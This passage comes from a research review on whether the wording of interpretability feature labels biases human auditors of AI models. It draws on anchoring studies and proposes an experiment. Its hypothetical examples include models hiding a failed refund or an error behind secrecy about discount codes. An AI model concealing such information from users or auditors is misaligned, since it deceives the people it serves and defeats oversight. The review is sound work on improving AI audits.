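Having someone argue the other side did not remove the effect either. In a 2005 experiment with a rape case, defence lawyers recommended longer sentences when the prosecutor had demanded 34 months than when the demand was 12, although none of them reported trying to match it. Judges and prosecutors acting as the trial judge then each saw one of these recommendations and the demand that preceded it. Their sentences also followed the prosecutor's demand, mainly because the defence recommendations had shifted towards it. A second reviewer who sees a developer's label before questioning it could pass on its influence in the same way.

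### Does being first matter?

Englich reports that judges gave lower sentences if the defence spoke first, which suggests that the first number has more influence. Imhoff and Nickolaus tested this with 475 advanced law students at several German universities and published their analysis plan in advance. Each student read a manslaughter file in which the prosecution demanded 105 or 153 months and the defence 27 or 75, and the order of the demands varied. Both sides' demands influenced the sentences, but the order made no difference.

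The students could turn back and reread either demand, as a judge can consult notes. An auditor who can see two labels side by side might also give weight to both, whichever came first. Imhoff and Nickolaus thought the two demands had most likely influenced different people. If that also happens with labels, a team's average judgment could look balanced even though its members disagreed sharply.

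### How large and how reliable the effect is

Bystranowski and colleagues combined 29 studies of legal decisions, with 8,549 participants in total. The average effect was 0.58 when researchers compared an anchor with no anchor, and 0.91 when they compared a high anchor with a low one. Bystranowski and colleagues found signs that some studies with weak results had gone unpublished, which would make these averages too high. They also found preliminary evidence that an anchor's influence depends on its relevance and on legal expertise.

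*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* covers a much broader literature, with 2,601 results. The average effect is 0.825 standard deviations. If answers follow a bell curve, about 80% of people given a high anchor answer above the average for people given a low one. The effect remains large after a correction for unpublished results. But anchoring is weaker or absent when the anchor is random, when it concerns a different quantity from the one being estimated, or when people have an incentive to be accurate.

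That makes the dice results less reliable than their fame suggests. They may be correct for those lawyers and that procedure, but they are a poor guide to how strongly an irrelevant number usually affects experts. The evidence is stronger for anchors that seem relevant, but with those it is harder to tell how much of the reaction is bias.

Later work has not supported some of the more surprising claims about anchoring. Englich's review cites an experiment in which numbers shown too briefly for people to notice influenced their estimates. FORRT's *Subliminal anchoring* reports that two large preregistered replications found no such effect. Replication Index's *Incidental Anchoring Bites the Dust* reaches a similar conclusion about numbers that happen to appear near a question. So the digits in a name like "feature 20417" probably have little effect on an auditor's judgment.

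Developers would also struggle to select auditors who resist anchoring. Röseler, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, analysed 41 studies in which people answered several anchored questions. People's susceptibility on one question correlated only weakly with their susceptibility on another (about 0.13 on average), so someone who ignores one anchor may still follow the next.

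### Forensic examiners who know the case

Hearing that a suspect has confessed gives a forensic examiner a verbal hypothesis, much as a label gives one to an auditor. Dror, Charlton and Péron studied the influence of such hypotheses in *Contextual Information Renders Experts Vulnerable to Making Erroneous Identifications* (2006). They gave each of five experienced fingerprint examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had declared a match about five years earlier but didn't recognise. A colleague told each examiner that the prints were the ones the FBI had wrongly matched in its investigation of the 2004 Madrid train bombings, and asked them to ignore that information.

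Only one examiner still called the prints a match. Three said they did not match, and one said there was not enough information to decide. The result is striking, but there were only five examiners. Nobody re-examined the same prints without the story, so some of the changes could have been ordinary inconsistency.

A follow-up by Dror and Charlton, *Why Experts Make Errors* (2006), included that comparison. Six examiners each judged eight pairs that they had judged before. For half of the pairs, they were given information suggesting their earlier answer was wrong, such as that the suspect had confessed or had been in custody at the time of the crime. They changed 4 of 24 decisions with this information and 2 of 24 without it. The difference is in the expected direction but could easily be due to chance, and most decisions stayed the same.

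In *Subjectivity and Bias in Forensic DNA Mixture Interpretation*, Dror and Hampikian (2011) re-examined DNA evidence from a rape case. The original examiners, who knew the background of the case, had concluded that a suspect could not be excluded as a source of the DNA. Dror and Hampikian gave the same data to 17 other examiners without the background. Twelve excluded the suspect, four found the evidence inconclusive, and one agreed with the original conclusion. The background may have influenced the original examiners, but the 17 also disagreed among themselves, so the study is stronger evidence that the data left room for judgment than that context affected the conclusion.

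Like the ambiguous drawings, mixed DNA can be read in several ways. An early label probably matters less for a feature that is active only on the word "return".

### An early diagnosis as a verbal anchor

Diagnoses are more like labels than numbers are, and doctors often receive a diagnosis from someone else. A diagnosis can also affect which tests a doctor orders, and therefore what evidence is available later.

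Ly, Shekelle and Song examined this in *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making* (2023), using the records of about 108,000 patients with heart failure who came to US veterans' emergency departments with shortness of breath. Heart failure can cause shortness of breath, but so can a pulmonary embolism, a dangerous blood clot in the lungs. Staff recorded the reason for each visit before the doctor saw the patient, and they mentioned heart failure in about 4% of cases.

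Doctors tested about 13% of patients overall for an embolism. After adjustment for other differences, they were 4.6 percentage points less likely to test patients whose notes mentioned heart failure, and took about 15 minutes longer when they did test them. They also diagnosed fewer embolisms in these patients during the visit. Yet patients with and without the mention were about equally likely to be diagnosed with an embolism within 30 days, which suggests that those with the mention did not have a lower risk.

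This was not an experiment, so the patients whose notes mentioned heart failure may have differed in ways that the records don't show. All the patients had heart failure, so the phrase was accurate, but it may have misled doctors by making one true fact seem to explain the symptom. An accurate label could mislead an auditor in the same way. A model that is keeping a company's discount codes secret, as instructed, might also be hiding an error, and the label "secrecy" would fit both.

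Early suggestions can also help. In a 2015 trial with simulated patients, Kostopoulou and colleagues found that family doctors diagnosed slightly more cases correctly when they saw a list of possible diagnoses before asking questions. Unlike such a list, which keeps several explanations in view, a dashboard usually shows only one explanation.

### Tests that can only agree

People also tend to choose tests that are likely to fit their existing hypothesis. In a 1960 experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason, students had to discover a rule for sequences of three numbers, starting from the example 2, 4, 6. They proposed other sequences, and Wason told them whether each one followed the rule. Many guessed "numbers that go up by two" and tried sequences such as 8, 10, 12, which fitted. The rule was that the numbers had to increase, so trying 1, 2, 3 would have shown these students that their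 guess was too narrow. Only 6 of the 29 students gave the correct rule the first time they announced an answer.

Klayman and Ha (1987) pointed out that looking for cases that fit a hypothesis is often sensible. If the real rule had been narrower than "go up by two", some of the students' sequences would have broken it, and the students would have learned that their guess was wrong. The strategy fails when the hypothesis is narrower than the real rule.

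This could easily happen with entry 20417, which is active when a speaker withholds information. An auditor who thinks it detects deception might write ten passages in which somebody lies to hide something, and the feature would be active on all ten. To learn that the feature can be active without a lie, the auditor would need a passage in which somebody openly declines to answer.

Labels for people can affect tests in the same way. Snyder and Swann (*Hypothesis-Testing Processes in Social Interaction*, 1978) had students choose questions from a list to find out whether somebody was an extravert or an introvert. Those testing for extraversion mostly chose questions that suited extraverts, such as what the person would do to liven up a party. Even a shy person's answer could sound extraverted. However, the list contained many leading questions, and Trope and Bassok later found that people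 prefer questions that distinguish between the possibilities when these are available. The tools a dashboard offers may therefore matter as much as the auditor's habits.

### First impressions of explainable systems

In *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust and the Impact of First Impressions with Intelligent Systems* (2020), Nourani and colleagues studied a related effect in people who use AI systems that explain their answers. Participants reviewed the answers of an image classifier. The classifier's overall accuracy was the same for everyone, but some participants saw most of its errors at the start and others at the end.

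In this study, people who knew the subject well trusted the system less throughout if they saw its errors early. If they saw correct answers first, they adjusted their trust as the system's performance changed. Novices tended to rely on the system too much because they could not recognise its errors. Expertise therefore made participants more sensitive to a bad first impression.

A second study, *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance in Explainable AI Systems* (2021), used a system that answered questions about videos. People who saw the system's strengths first made more mistakes later because they accepted its wrong answers. Those who saw its weaknesses first relied more on their own judgment but underestimated what it could do.

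These first impressions came from the systems' performance, which is real evidence, not from a name. The studies suggest that an overseer's early experience with a dashboard can influence how much they rely on later labels, but don't show that the first label for a component has the same effect.

### How an early label could steer an audit

No study in this literature has followed auditors from a feature's first label to their final conclusion, so the rest of this account is inference. In most of the courtroom experiments, everyone received the same case file, but an auditor decides what to read and test. A first label could therefore influence which evidence an auditor collects, and so affect the conclusion even if the auditor weighs that evidence fairly.

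The label could first affect which examples the auditor opens. In five of the twenty texts that activate entry 20417 most strongly, the speaker also lies. An auditor who sees the label "deception" and has time for four texts might pick four that look deceitful from their opening lines. All four would then seem to confirm the label. If the auditor picked four at random, the chance that all four contained lies would be about 1 in 1,000.

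The label could also determine which steering tests the auditor runs. Suppose turning the feature down makes the model reveal a discount code in 30 of 100 conversations instead of 4, but doesn't change how often it makes false statements. An auditor testing for "deception" would probably count false statements, find no change, and conclude that the feature does little. If the label had been "secrecy", the auditor would more likely have counted revealed codes and found a large effect.

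The label could also affect when an auditor stops searching. Suppose a label is wrong, but each test still has a 20% chance of appearing to support it. An auditor who runs one test has a 20% chance of apparent confirmation, while one who runs up to five independent tests and stops at the first supportive result has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵). If the label is reassuring, such as "discretion", the auditor may also stop early, satisfied with the first harmless example.

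## What has been measured when people judge AI systems by their labels?

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment that randomly varies the wording of the label on a real component and records what overseers decide. Of the studies that come close, some changed only the name of a whole AI system, some gave people explanations made of named concepts, and a few tested whether feature labels help with a task.

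### One system under ten names

In *Look! It’s a Computer Program! It’s an Algorithm! It’s AI!* (2022), Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues asked 397 people, mostly in the UK, to each rate one of ten terms that researchers use for automated decision systems. Participants learned nothing about the system except the term. The table shows the highest and lowest average ratings on a scale from 1 to 5, and how much of the variation in ratings the choice of term explained.

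| Property | Highest-rated term | Lowest-rated term | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | Computer (4.34) | Sophisticated statistical model (2.29) | 44% |
| Tangibility | Computer (4.19) | Decision support system (2.05) | 36% |
| Competence | Computer (4.23) | Sophisticated statistical model (3.44) | 18% |
| Controllability | Computer (4.22) | Decision support system (3.37) | 14% |
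| Human-likeness | Artificial intelligence (2.39) | Computer (1.65) | 14% |
| Complexity | Robot (3.82) | Automated system (3.19) | 11% |

The terms aren't synonyms, so not all of this is bias. A computer is an object that people can touch, and most people have used one.

The same participants also compared the system with a human on thirteen tasks, such as forecasting the weather and diagnosing mental illness. The term used for the system made no significant difference to these comparisons. Langer and colleagues suggest that an explicit comparison with a human leads people to treat every term as "not a human".

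In a second experiment, 622 people read about a worker called Chris. In one version, a system evaluated his performance from recordings of his calls with customers. In the other, it assigned him a piece of machinery to check. The story used one of six terms for the system, or said that a manager made the decision. Participants rated their trust in the decision from 1 to 7.

| Who or what decided | Trust when evaluating Chris | Trust when assigning work |
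|---|---|---|
| A manager | 4.61 | 5.38 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 3.67 | 4.60 |
| Algorithm | 3.06 | 4.73 |
| Robot | 3.04 | 5.14 |
| Automated system | 2.77 | 4.86 |
| Computer program | 2.66 | 5.28 |
| Artificial intelligence | 2.48 | 4.94 |

When the system evaluated work, people trusted a "sophisticated statistical model" more than "artificial intelligence" by 1.19 points, which is nearly one standard deviation. When it assigned work, they trusted a "sophisticated statistical model" least of all the terms. No term sounded trustworthy in general, so a label that reassures an auditor in one setting might not in another. The task also mattered more than the term, as trust in "artificial intelligence" was about two and a half points higher for assigning work than for evaluating it.

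Ratings of fairness depended on the term in much the same way, but ratings of procedural justice did not. Langer and colleagues measured procedural justice with seven questions and the other two ratings with one question each. They suspect the term's effects cancelled out across the seven questions.

The experiment repeated part of an earlier study by Lee, who found no significant difference between trust in a manager and trust in an "algorithm" to assign work. Langer and colleagues got the same result when they called the system a "robot" or a "computer program", but people trusted it significantly less than a manager when it was described by any of the other four terms, including "algorithm". The choice of term can therefore determine whether a study seems to replicate, but it can't fully explain why these two studies disagree, because both used "algorithm".

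These effects apply to people who noticed the term, because the researchers excluded anyone who could not recall it afterwards. Participants also had almost no other information to judge by. Langer and colleagues expect that specific information, such as a system's accuracy in tests, would weaken the term's effect, but they did not test this.

### Does the name change what people do?

Trust ratings record only opinions, but Chacon, Montecino and colleagues (2026), in *The influence of terminology on use and preference in algorithmic systems*, measured how far people followed advice. They randomly assigned 568 participants to one of several terms for an AI system and to one of two tasks, predicting share prices or measuring romantic attraction.

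The study measured the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from a first estimate towards the advice, as a share of the distance between the two. If a person first estimates a share price at $100, receives advice of $120 and changes the estimate to $105, the weight is 5 / 20 = 0.25. In both tasks, participants were more likely to follow advice from an "algorithm" than from a "chatbot".

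This is the best evidence so far that a name can change a decision about an AI system. However, "algorithm" and "chatbot" suggest different kinds of software, and somebody might reasonably doubt that a chatbot is good at predicting share prices. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the name's effect was a mistake.

Results for human-like descriptions are mixed. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie and Druga (2024) gave 954 people descriptions of fictitious systems in either human-like or plain language. Overall, the human-like descriptions did not affect trust, and the type of product seemed to matter more. But *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) cites many studies in which human-like names, faces and conversational styles increased trust. Faces and conversational styles are features of the system itself, whereas Inie and Druga changed only the description.

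*Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* also argues that human-like cues should make a system seem less risky, because they increase trust and people who trust a system see less risk in it. This may not hold for components, since the label "deception" makes a feature sound both more like a person and more dangerous.

### Explanations made of named concepts

In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) studied people working with concept bottleneck models. These networks first predict named concepts and then base their answer on those predictions. A model that identifies birds might predict wing colour and beak shape before it names the species.

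In one of their two studies, 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten skin conditions from photographs. The model suggested a diagnosis and showed its predictions for concepts such as "plaque" and "scale". Participants could change a concept's value with a slider and see whether the diagnosis changed.

The model diagnosed 70% of the photographs correctly. Participants agreed with its first diagnosis in 82% of cases where they left the concepts alone and in 66% of cases where they changed one. Furby and colleagues conclude that changing concepts helped people match their trust to the model's real accuracy, and that people who didn't change any trusted it too much. But participants chose when to use the sliders, and they probably used them more when they already doubted the diagnosis, which alone could explain the gap.

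The other study is better evidence because it randomly assigned people to different explanations. It had 104 participants, mostly university staff and students, who played blackjack with advice from a model. One model recommended the right move about 99% of the time and another about 81%. Some participants saw only the recommended move, while others also saw concepts such as the total value of their cards.

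| Model | What participants saw | Agreed with the model | Made the right move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% accurate | Move only | 79.8% | 84.6% |
| 99% accurate | Move and concepts | 84.5% | 91.0% |
| 81% accurate | Move only | 70.4% | 78.1% |
| 81% accurate | Move and concepts | 73.9% | 81.4% |

Seeing the concepts increased both agreement and accuracy, though the results were only just significant on one-sided tests (p = 0.036 and 0.042). Other participants could also adjust the concepts. Those who adjusted them agreed with the model more often than those who didn't, but they did not make significantly more correct moves, so some of their extra trust was misplaced.

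Everyone in each study saw the same concept names, so neither study measured the effect of wording. The names were also more reliable than most feature labels, because the researchers had trained the models to predict those concepts.

### When understanding a model reduces trust

More trust isn't always better. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) showed 818 people, mostly non-experts, charts explaining a model's loan decisions. The training data made the model more likely to recommend loans for men. In one example, a man and a woman differed only in sex, and the model recommended a loan for only one of them.

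The first part of the research compared charts from six existing tools. People who understood the model better tended to trust it less, apparently because they noticed the discrimination. The correlation was weak (−0.28), and understanding no longer predicted trust once the researchers accounted for perceived bias.

Follow-up experiments tested whether these links were causal. Making the model fairer increased trust by 0.44 standard deviations. Changing only the chart, so that people noticed less bias in an equally unfair model, also increased trust, by 0.19 standard deviations.

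That second effect is small, and its reported significance (p < 0.001) may be overstated. With about 75 people per group, a difference this small would normally reach that level only if the analysis counted several answers from each person as separate data points.

Kaufman and colleagues removed differences in terminology to study visual design. For instance, some tools call a model's starting prediction the "base value" and others call it the "bias value". "Bias" is a technical term here, unrelated to discrimination, but it could easily alarm someone checking a model for unfairness. Comparing the two terms would have directly tested the effect of a label's tone.

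### Feature labels in use

He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used labels from a feature dictionary in *SAEExplainer*, unlike the studies described so far. They trained language models to label features and rewarded labels that led another model to write texts on which the labeled feature was active.

To evaluate the labels, three people each judged 50 features. For each feature, they read a label and two texts with similar meanings, and chose the text they thought was more likely to activate the feature. Guessing would give each person 25 correct answers on average.

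| Source of the labels | Average correct answers out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Neuronpedia's default labels | 31.0 |
| Activation Oracles, models trained to answer questions about activations | 31.7 |
| GPT | 37.3 |
| Claude | 40.7 |
| SAEExplainer | 43.7 |

This task is harder than telling active passages from random ones, and Neuronpedia's default labels did only slightly better than guessing. The two best sources differ by three answers in 50, which could be chance. Like a detection score, the test measures how useful a label is, not whether its wording biases anyone.

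*C²R* (2026) gives some support for using a language model in place of human judges in such tests. Three people predicted when 30 features would be active, and GPT-5-mini's answers matched theirs 97.3% of the time. This shows that the model can apply a label as people do, but not that it would match an auditor's judgment of how worrying the word "deception" is.

In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) used a language model, Qwen3-14B, to simulate an overseer. They trained one small language model on toxic comments and another on non-toxic ones. Qwen3-14B read a prompt and one model's continuation, then judged whether that model was toxic. In some conditions, it also read descriptions, which it had written itself, of one to five features that were important for the text.

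One or two descriptions did not improve the simulated overseer's accuracy. Three improved it by 2 percentage points, four by 3 and five by 4. Guo and colleagues calculated that an ideal reader could have got nearly all the useful information from three descriptions, so the simulated overseer missed much of the useful information in them.

Even the small improvement may not be entirely due to the descriptions, because only the instructions that included them told Qwen3-14B that it was "a model security analyst". The researchers also did not vary the wording of the descriptions, and a person might have used the descriptions differently.

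Guo and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews with help from a classifier. Highlighting the words that mattered most to the classifier improved people's accuracy by 10 percentage points. Highlighting random words improved it by 7 points, and the difference could be due to chance. Perhaps any highlighting made people take the classifier's answer more seriously. If so, an uninformative label could have a similar effect on an auditor, and a study that only compares labels with no labels would not reveal this.

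### Why the question is still open

None of these studies combined different wordings, real components and qualified human judges.

| Study | What differed between conditions | Who judged | What they judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langer and colleagues | Term for a whole system | Members of the public | Properties, fairness and trust |
| Chacon and colleagues | Term for a whole system | Study participants | Estimates, after advice |
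| Inie and Druga | Description of a whole system | Survey participants | Trust |
| Furby and colleagues | Type of explanation | 12 with dermatology expertise, 104 others | Diagnoses and blackjack moves |
| Kaufman and colleagues | Design of a chart, fairness of the model | Mostly non-experts | Bias and trust |
| He and colleagues | Source of the label | 3 annotators | Which text activates a feature |
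| Guo and colleagues | Number of feature descriptions | A language model | Whether a model is toxic |

It is hard to predict from these results what an auditor would do. Auditors know more than the public and have more evidence to read, which should make them rely less on a single word, but they may have only a few minutes to look at each feature. A component's label also makes a more specific claim than a system's name, because "deception" identifies a fault while "algorithm" reveals little about what a system does wrong.

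### An experiment that would answer it

Researchers would need models whose faults they already know. They could train sixteen versions of an open model for customer service, eight of which hide something they should disclose, such as a failed refund. Each auditor would review eight of the sixteen and decide whether to release each one.

For each model, all auditors would see the same transcripts and feature records, except for the label on one important feature. The display could resemble the one in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). That tool has a card for each feature, showing its description, the description's score and how much the feature contributed to the result. It also highlights the words in the main text on which the feature was active. The experiment would have to omit the longer description that the tool shows on request, because it would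 reveal wording other than the label being tested.

For entry 20417, the invented feature that is active when a speaker withholds information, the labels might be:

| Breadth | Familiarity | Alarming | Reassuring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | Familiar | "secrecy" | "discretion" |
| Broad | Coined | "infosuppression" | "inforeserve" |
| Narrow | Familiar | "secrecy when questioned" | "discretion when questioned" |
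| Narrow | Coined | "infosuppression when questioned" | "inforeserve when questioned" |

The other features would need their own sets of labels, with pairs such as "circumvention" and "workaround". Each auditor would see four alarming and four reassuring labels, and never the same feature under two names. Every verdict would provide evidence about breadth, tone and familiarity, because each label combines all three.

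A pilot study would check that people find one column more alarming than the other. Researchers would also check that the two labels in each row get almost the same detection score. They should test both labels on the same passages, since scores for a single feature vary so much from one sample to another.

When labels differ in breadth, researchers should ask which label leads to more correct verdicts rather than whether the verdicts differ. Auditors would have good reason to react differently to "secrecy" and "secrecy when questioned", because the second label fits fewer of the feature's texts.

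Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation adds nothing for an ideal reader if it only restates evidence the reader already has. By similar reasoning, two equally accurate labels that differ in tone should lead an ideal reader to the same verdict when they are attached to the same full record.

An auditor who sees "secrecy" may reasonably suppose that somebody had a reason to prefer it to "discretion", and this inference could explain an apparent effect of tone. To test this, the experimenters could tell half of the auditors that a computer had picked each label at random from several that fitted equally well. If the tone still affected these auditors, the inference would not explain the effect.

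Some records should show a number instead of a label. Comparing these with the others would reveal whether "secrecy" makes auditors more cautious, "discretion" makes them less cautious, or both. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) used a similar precaution when checking its labels. A language model classified features from the words most closely associated with them, without seeing the researchers' labels.

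The experimenters should also pay auditors for correct verdicts, because anchoring tends to weaken when people have a reason to be accurate.

Researchers can tell whether more caution is an improvement if they know which models are faulty. Suppose half the models are faulty, and auditors who see reassuring labels hold back 60% of the faulty models and 20% of the sound ones, or 40% overall. If alarming labels raise these figures to 70% and 30%, the overall rate rises to 50%, but auditors are only more cautious and no better at telling the models apart. If alarming labels instead raise the figure for faulty models to 80% and leave the figure for sound ones at 20%, the overall rate is also 50%, but the labels have helped auditors find faults.

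### How many auditors it would take

A rough calculation of the sample size starts from the two rates at which auditors hold models back, p₁ and p₂. For the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number of verdicts needed for each tone is

n = 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

With rates of 40% and 50%, this is 7.85 × (0.24 + 0.25) / 0.01, or about 385 verdicts for each tone. The table shows the total for different effect sizes.

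| Held back with reassuring and alarming labels | Total verdicts | Auditors, at eight verdicts each |
|---|---|---|
| 40% and 60% | 190 | 24 |
| 40% and 50% | 770 | 97 |
| 40% and 45% | 3,062 | 383 |

A difference of 10 points seems a sensible target. Bell and colleagues found a similar difference between "cancer" and "lesion" among women who were given no figures about treatment, but well-informed auditors might react much less.

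If the records with numbers instead of labels also needed 385 verdicts, the total would rise to about 145 auditors. Testing whether tone matters more for familiar words than for coined ones would take about four times as many verdicts as testing tone alone, even if the difference between the two tone effects were also 10 points.

The formula treats all verdicts as independent, although each auditor gives eight. Some auditors are stricter than others, but this matters less when each auditor sees both tones. If the effect of tone varied a lot between auditors or between features, the experiment would need more auditors and more features.

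Finding even 97 qualified people would be difficult. The studies by He and colleagues and by Kim and colleagues each had only three human judges. Researchers could recruit people who already test software or AI systems for faults, train them to read feature records, and admit only those who pass a test on models outside the experiment.

With 770 verdicts, the margin of error would be about 7 percentage points. If the two tones produced the same rate, a 10-point effect would be unlikely, but a 5-point effect would still be possible.

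## Which ways of naming and presenting components reduce the bias?

Developers can test labels more strictly, show more than one, hide them, or control when an auditor sees them. These remedies solve different problems. For example, making a broad label more precise stops an auditor from reading too much into it, but doesn't remove the difference in tone between "secrecy" and "discretion". Researchers have mostly used language models as judges to test new kinds of label, and have borrowed most of the procedures for presenting labels from fields such as forensic science. Very few have tested any of these remedies with people checking a model.

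### Near misses

Automated labels are often too broad, and an ordinary detection test can miss this because its inactive passages are unrelated to the label. Suppose an explainer labels entry 20417 "sensitive conversations". Using this label, a judge recognises nine of ten active passages and rules out nine of ten random inactive ones, on topics such as football and recipes, for a score of 0.90. If a developer replaces the random passages with inactive passages closer to the label, such as one in which a press officer answers every question, the judge may rule out only two of the ten. The score then falls to (0.9 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.55, barely better than guessing.

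Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, find near misses by looking for sentences that resemble those that activate a feature but don't activate it themselves. Testing with these sentences exposed biases in existing explanation methods. The researchers also improved explanations by dividing each one into components and by having the explainer refine it through a branching series of attempts. The research group EleutherAI had earlier proposed taking counterexamples from texts that activate similar features.

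He et al. describe a label that failed a stricter test. Neuronpedia had labeled one feature as web development instructions, but texts written to fit that label did not activate the feature at all. He et al.'s explainer narrowed the label to the programming language Dart, and texts written to fit the new label activated the feature strongly.

Counterexamples can also show that a mental term is too strong for a component. *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used them to test features that seemed to represent reasoning, and none met the paper's criteria for genuine reasoning.

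A more detailed label also needs a test that can check the details. Zhang and Wang created 80 synthetic features with known correct explanations, then wrote a false version of each explanation that swapped what activated the feature strongly with what activated it moderately. For example, "strongest for lies, weaker for silence" would become "strongest for silence, weaker for lies". Scoring methods that use only whether a feature is active scored the correct version higher for at most 22 of the 80 features. DAME, a method that uses the strength of activation, scored it higher for all 80.

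These tests take computing time but none of the auditor's time, so they are easy to recommend. However, nobody has shown that the resulting labels help auditors make better decisions.

### Telling similar features apart

McCann proposed discrimination scoring to deal with labels that fit many features at once. It tests whether a label helps a judge distinguish a feature from the features most similar to it.

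The first step is to find the *k* features whose activity overlaps most with the given feature's. Overlap is the number of texts that activate both features divided by the number that activate at least one. If 60 texts activate both and another 40 activate only one, the overlap is 60 / 100 = 0.6.

For each similar feature *g*, the judge then compares pairs of texts. One text, t⁺, activates the original feature but not *g*, and the other, t⁻, activates *g* but not the original. The score is

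S = (1 / *k*) × Σ P(J(t⁺) > J(t⁻))

where J(t) is the judge's estimate, based on the label, of the probability that text t activates the original feature. P is the share of pairs in which the judge gives t⁺ the higher estimate, and the sum runs over the *k* similar features.

Suppose one "plural nouns" feature is active in algebra, while a similar feature is active on plural nouns that come before "are". Here are the judge's estimates for four invented pairs of texts, with the estimate for t⁺ first:

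| t⁺ (algebra) | t⁻ (before "are") | With "plural nouns" | With "plural nouns in algebra" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "add the two fractions" | "the dogs are asleep" | 0.92 and 0.94 | 0.96 and 0.05 |
| "find both roots" | "my keys are missing" | 0.93 and 0.90 | 0.91 and 0.04 |
| "factor these polynomials" | "the shops are shut" | 0.91 and 0.95 | 0.97 and 0.03 |
| "eliminate the variables" | "her shoes are wet" | 0.94 and 0.92 | 0.95 and 0.06 |

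With the label "plural nouns", the judge ranks two of the four pairs correctly and scores 0.5. The label is true of both texts in every pair, so the small differences between the estimates are noise. With "plural nouns in algebra", the judge ranks all four correctly and scores 1.

McCann estimates that comparing each feature with eight others, using four pairs for each, would take about 32 times as much computation as one detection score. Dividing the detection score by the number of features with the same label would take less. A score of 0.95 for "plural nouns", a label shared by 101 features, would become about 0.009. But a labeller could avoid this penalty by adding a meaningless word, because only identical labels count as shared. Both scores would also penalise a developer for giving the same name to features that represent the same concept.

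McCann has not run either method on automated labels. If a judge applied "secrecy" and "discretion" to the same texts, neither method would give a reason to prefer one word over the other.

### Saying more than one phrase

A dashboard can keep a short label and add information beside it. The easiest information to add is any caveat the labeller has already written. In the collection that McCann studied, experts had added notes to 70 features, and 39 of the notes contained hedges such as "mostly" or "except". The note on one "plural nouns" feature read "mainly in PPs [prepositional phrases], object position. not sure if spurious". An auditor who saw that note would be less likely to rely on the label.

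Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) give each feature five labels in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*. They collect 1,000 texts that strongly activate the feature, sort them into five groups by similarity, and have a language model label each group. To score a label, they measure how often texts written to fit it activate the feature more than other texts do. A label no better than chance scores 0.5.

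For neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, the best of the five labels scored 0.85 on average, compared with 0.64 for a method that writes only one label. This comparison favors the new method, because the best of five attempts will usually beat a single one. Even when the researchers gave features labels that belonged to other features, the best of the five scored 0.65. The average of the five correct labels was also 0.65, and an auditor who sees all five doesn't know which is best. For features from sparse autoencoders, the best of five did no better than a rival method's single label (0.57 for both on one model, and 0.54 compared with 0.58 on another).

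The five labels describe different groups of texts, so they would seldom include both a harsher and a gentler name for the same group. To reduce the effect of valence, a developer could ask for both names for the same texts and display them together, as in "secrecy / discretion". Conflicting labels from different explainers could supply these alternatives. This seems worth trying, but nobody appears to have tested it on auditors.

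Showing a score with the label, as in "secrecy (0.62)", gives an auditor some warning that the label may not fit. But van der Ben and colleagues found that a single feature's score depends heavily on which passages the test happens to include, so a range would be less misleading than one number. The score could also anchor the auditor's judgment. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, participants compared a criminal's face with possible matches. They judged a candidate as looking more like the criminal when told that the software had found a greater similarity, although the researchers had assigned the scores at random.

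Describing what activates a feature separately from what it does would discourage readers from assuming that a secrecy feature makes a model secretive. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) describe what a feature does based on the words it makes more likely. One feature activates on sentences about business competition and promotes words about war. Together, the two descriptions suggest expressions such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither would suggest alone.

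They compared the two descriptions by hand for 100 features, using only descriptions that had passed tests of accuracy:

| Relation between the descriptions | Share of features |
|---|---|
| Similar | 41% |
| Each adds something, and together they give a fuller meaning | 23% |
| The effect is a more general concept than the trigger | 23% |
| No clear relation | 13% |

A label describing only what triggers a feature would therefore have been incomplete for more than half of these features. On features from Gemma 2, combining the two kinds of information improved scores by 6 to 10 percentage points over the best single method, both for predicting what activates a feature and for recognising its effects.

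A one-sentence description of a component's effects may still be too simple. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, steered a feature labeled "AI self-disclaimer" in a small Qwen model. Without steering, 87.5% of the model's answers to questions about its identity contained a disclaimer about being an AI. When the researchers turned the feature up as far as they could, none did. At half that strength, the model adopted the voice of a contemplative philosopher, although only a minority of those replies were fully coherent. The researchers screened 50 features for similar changes and found no other coherent case in this model. This doesn't show that such changes are rare, because the model's text became repetitive before the steering was strong enough to change its style.

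They also found that turning down any one of three features left the model's recipes intact, but turning down all three filled the recipes with placeholder text. A description of effects should therefore include how strongly the researchers steered the feature and whether they steered it alone. "No effect when turned down" could otherwise reassure an auditor too much.

### Judging a feature from its examples

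Replacing descriptive names with arbitrary labels would prevent the words from influencing anyone. McDermott proposed this with "G0034", and a feature can likewise be identified only by a number, such as 20417. The auditor must then work out what the feature responds to from the texts that activate it.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, tested whether people can tell which passages activate a feature without seeing a label for it. They showed a person five short passages, four of which activated the same feature. The fifth, the intruder, activated other features but not this one, and the person had to find it. Random guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

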